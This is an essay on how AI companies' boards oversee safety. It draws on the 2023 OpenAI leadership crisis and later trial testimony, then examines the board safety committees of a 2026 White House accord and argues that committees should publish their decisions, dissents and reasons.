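When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it told the public only that he hadn't been "consistently candid in his communications", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The directors were reluctant to tell even the company's executives more. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

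A law firm, WilmerHale, then carried out a review for a new board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full review. The summary reported dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents, and attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that the summary didn't explain what had caused the loss of trust.

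Much of the missing explanation came out because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable mission. At the trial in spring 2026, former director Helen Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman had told the board an internal safety panel had reviewed three variants of a model, when it had reviewed only one. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud* reports that episodes like this gave her "real doubt" about whether she could trust him.

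OpenAI's summary may still have been accurate. A director can lose trust in a chief executive who misreports a safety review, even if the director doesn't think the product is dangerous. But nobody could have guessed from the summary that a safety review was involved, though one more sentence would have been enough to say so.

The testimony has weaknesses too. The witnesses were recalling events from several years earlier, and some had been on the losing side of the dispute. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, Altman said he believed he was, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reports, and it never decided whose account was right.

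Minutes might have shown, for example, what Altman told the directors about the three variants, but the best-known disclosures came from other records. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits released up to 1 May, early in the trial. They include e-mails, text messages, tax returns and incorporation papers, but no board minutes. The court may have released minutes later.

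In one of the e-mails, from November 2015, Altman told Musk that the new laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Seven years later, by Toner's account, the board wasn't told about ChatGPT in advance. ChatGPT was hardly a danger to humanity, so the launch might not have broken such a rule, but the board couldn't judge whether its consent was needed without knowing about the launch.

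The evidence about the dismissal was informal as well. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, wrote a memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, independent directors had asked him for screenshots to support his concerns. The memo was the document that best explained the board's thinking, but Sutskever sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he was afraid it would leak.

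When there is no agreed record, each side can quote whatever private notes it has. Musk's lawyers quoted a line from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to argue that Musk's co-founders had secretly wanted a for-profit company in 2017. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* by publishing more of Brockman's notes, including a conversation that labels each remark with the speaker's name or initials. These notes reveal more than most attributed minutes, but OpenAI published them eight years later, and only because they helped its case.

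### The accord's board committees

Under the White House accord of September 2026, each of the six signatories should have an independent committee of directors oversee its safety controls. The one-page document calls for four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and the board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the committee would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and be responsible for making sure the company fixed any problems.

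The committees will have little to review at first. According to CNA, the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027. The minimum standards for internal controls are due the same day. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to examine the controls, and some of the standards might be only days old when the directors met. At the first meeting, directors can establish that a company has a team, an auditor and a set of rules, but probably not whether they work.

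None of the published accounts of the accord mentions a duty to publish a record of the committee's review. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the audits and reviews but mentions no public report on them. In its statement of 3 December, the White House set a date for the meeting but not for publication. It asked the companies to announce, by the end of December, a process for introducing certain internal controls, but that announcement would come before the review and so couldn't include its results.

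Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, so it couldn't create a legal duty to publish. That duty would have to come from other law. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, comes fairly close. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of some risk assessments, but it doesn't require minutes or a record of how directors voted.

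In February 2027, then, all six companies could truthfully make the same announcement, that their committees had met and reviewed compliance, even if five committees had found nothing wrong and the sixth had received an alarming report from its auditor. Officials on the White House task force could ask to see the reports, but the task force doesn't have to publish what it learns either.

### Publishing decisions, dissents and reasons

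A company wouldn't need to publish full minutes to fix this. Suppose the invented company that makes Model K has a safety committee of four directors. On the day of the model's release, the committee could publish a record like this:

> We considered Model K on 4 May. The outside evaluator had got past the safeguard against biological misuse in 6 of 200 attempts. We delayed the release until the company had repaired the safeguard, which took 19 days. Three of us voted for the delay. One thought it unnecessary, because models already on sale give the same help. We have left out the questions the evaluator used, since they could help someone get past similar safeguards.

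Much of this isn't very sensitive. OpenAI already publishes "system cards", reports on the capabilities and risks of its models that include results from outside testers. The main information the public lacks is what directors did with the results.

Legal liability is the most serious objection. If Model K later helped someone make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would quote the six successful attempts, and the director's dissent would sound much worse than it did in May. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to stop asking for such tests or to stop recording disagreement. Either would be worse for safety than keeping the record private.

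Keeping the record private gives a company only limited protection, because stockholders, regulators and plaintiffs may be able to obtain it anyway. The Blue Bell case shows that recording nothing is risky too. A record of a 19-day delay would be good evidence that the directors took their duties seriously. Publication adds risk mainly for a company that releases a model despite a warning, which is when the public has the most reason to know. A law could reduce that risk by preventing plaintiffs from using a published dissent as proof of negligence, while still letting them use the test results.

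Competition law is less of an obstacle to publishing minutes than companies might suggest. It mainly forbids agreements between competitors, and one company's account of its own past decision isn't an agreement. Statements about the future need more care. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, with using a public call with investors to invite its only major rival to stop a price war. A safety committee that announced "we will delay our next model if our competitors delay theirs" might attract similar attention. It could avoid this by publishing only after a release and leaving out prices and future dates. The signatories' joint meetings on standards carry more risk because competitors attend them, though publishing an account of them might reassure a regulator.

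AI companies care about trade secrets. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. A judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. As with a public body, protecting trade secrets can justify leaving how a safeguard works out of the minutes, but not how the directors voted. A rival might learn from the record of Model K that the safeguard took 19 days to repair, but that information is worth little once the model is on sale.

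Frankness is the better argument for privacy because these committees are so small. Leaving out names would partly protect a lone dissenter on a committee of four, but not on Anthropic's committee if it still has only two members, since colleagues could easily guess who dissented. Directors might then settle their differences by telephone and vote unanimously. Fehrler and Hughes's experiments with published votes suggest that this risk is real. A committee of two or three could publish the arguments on each side and leave out the vote count.

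If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and its executives know this, US securities rules require the company to describe the disagreement publicly within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. The rules apply to Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and would apply to Anthropic if it listed. A director worried about safety can put a disagreement on the public record by resigning over it, but the committee then loses the member most likely to object in future.
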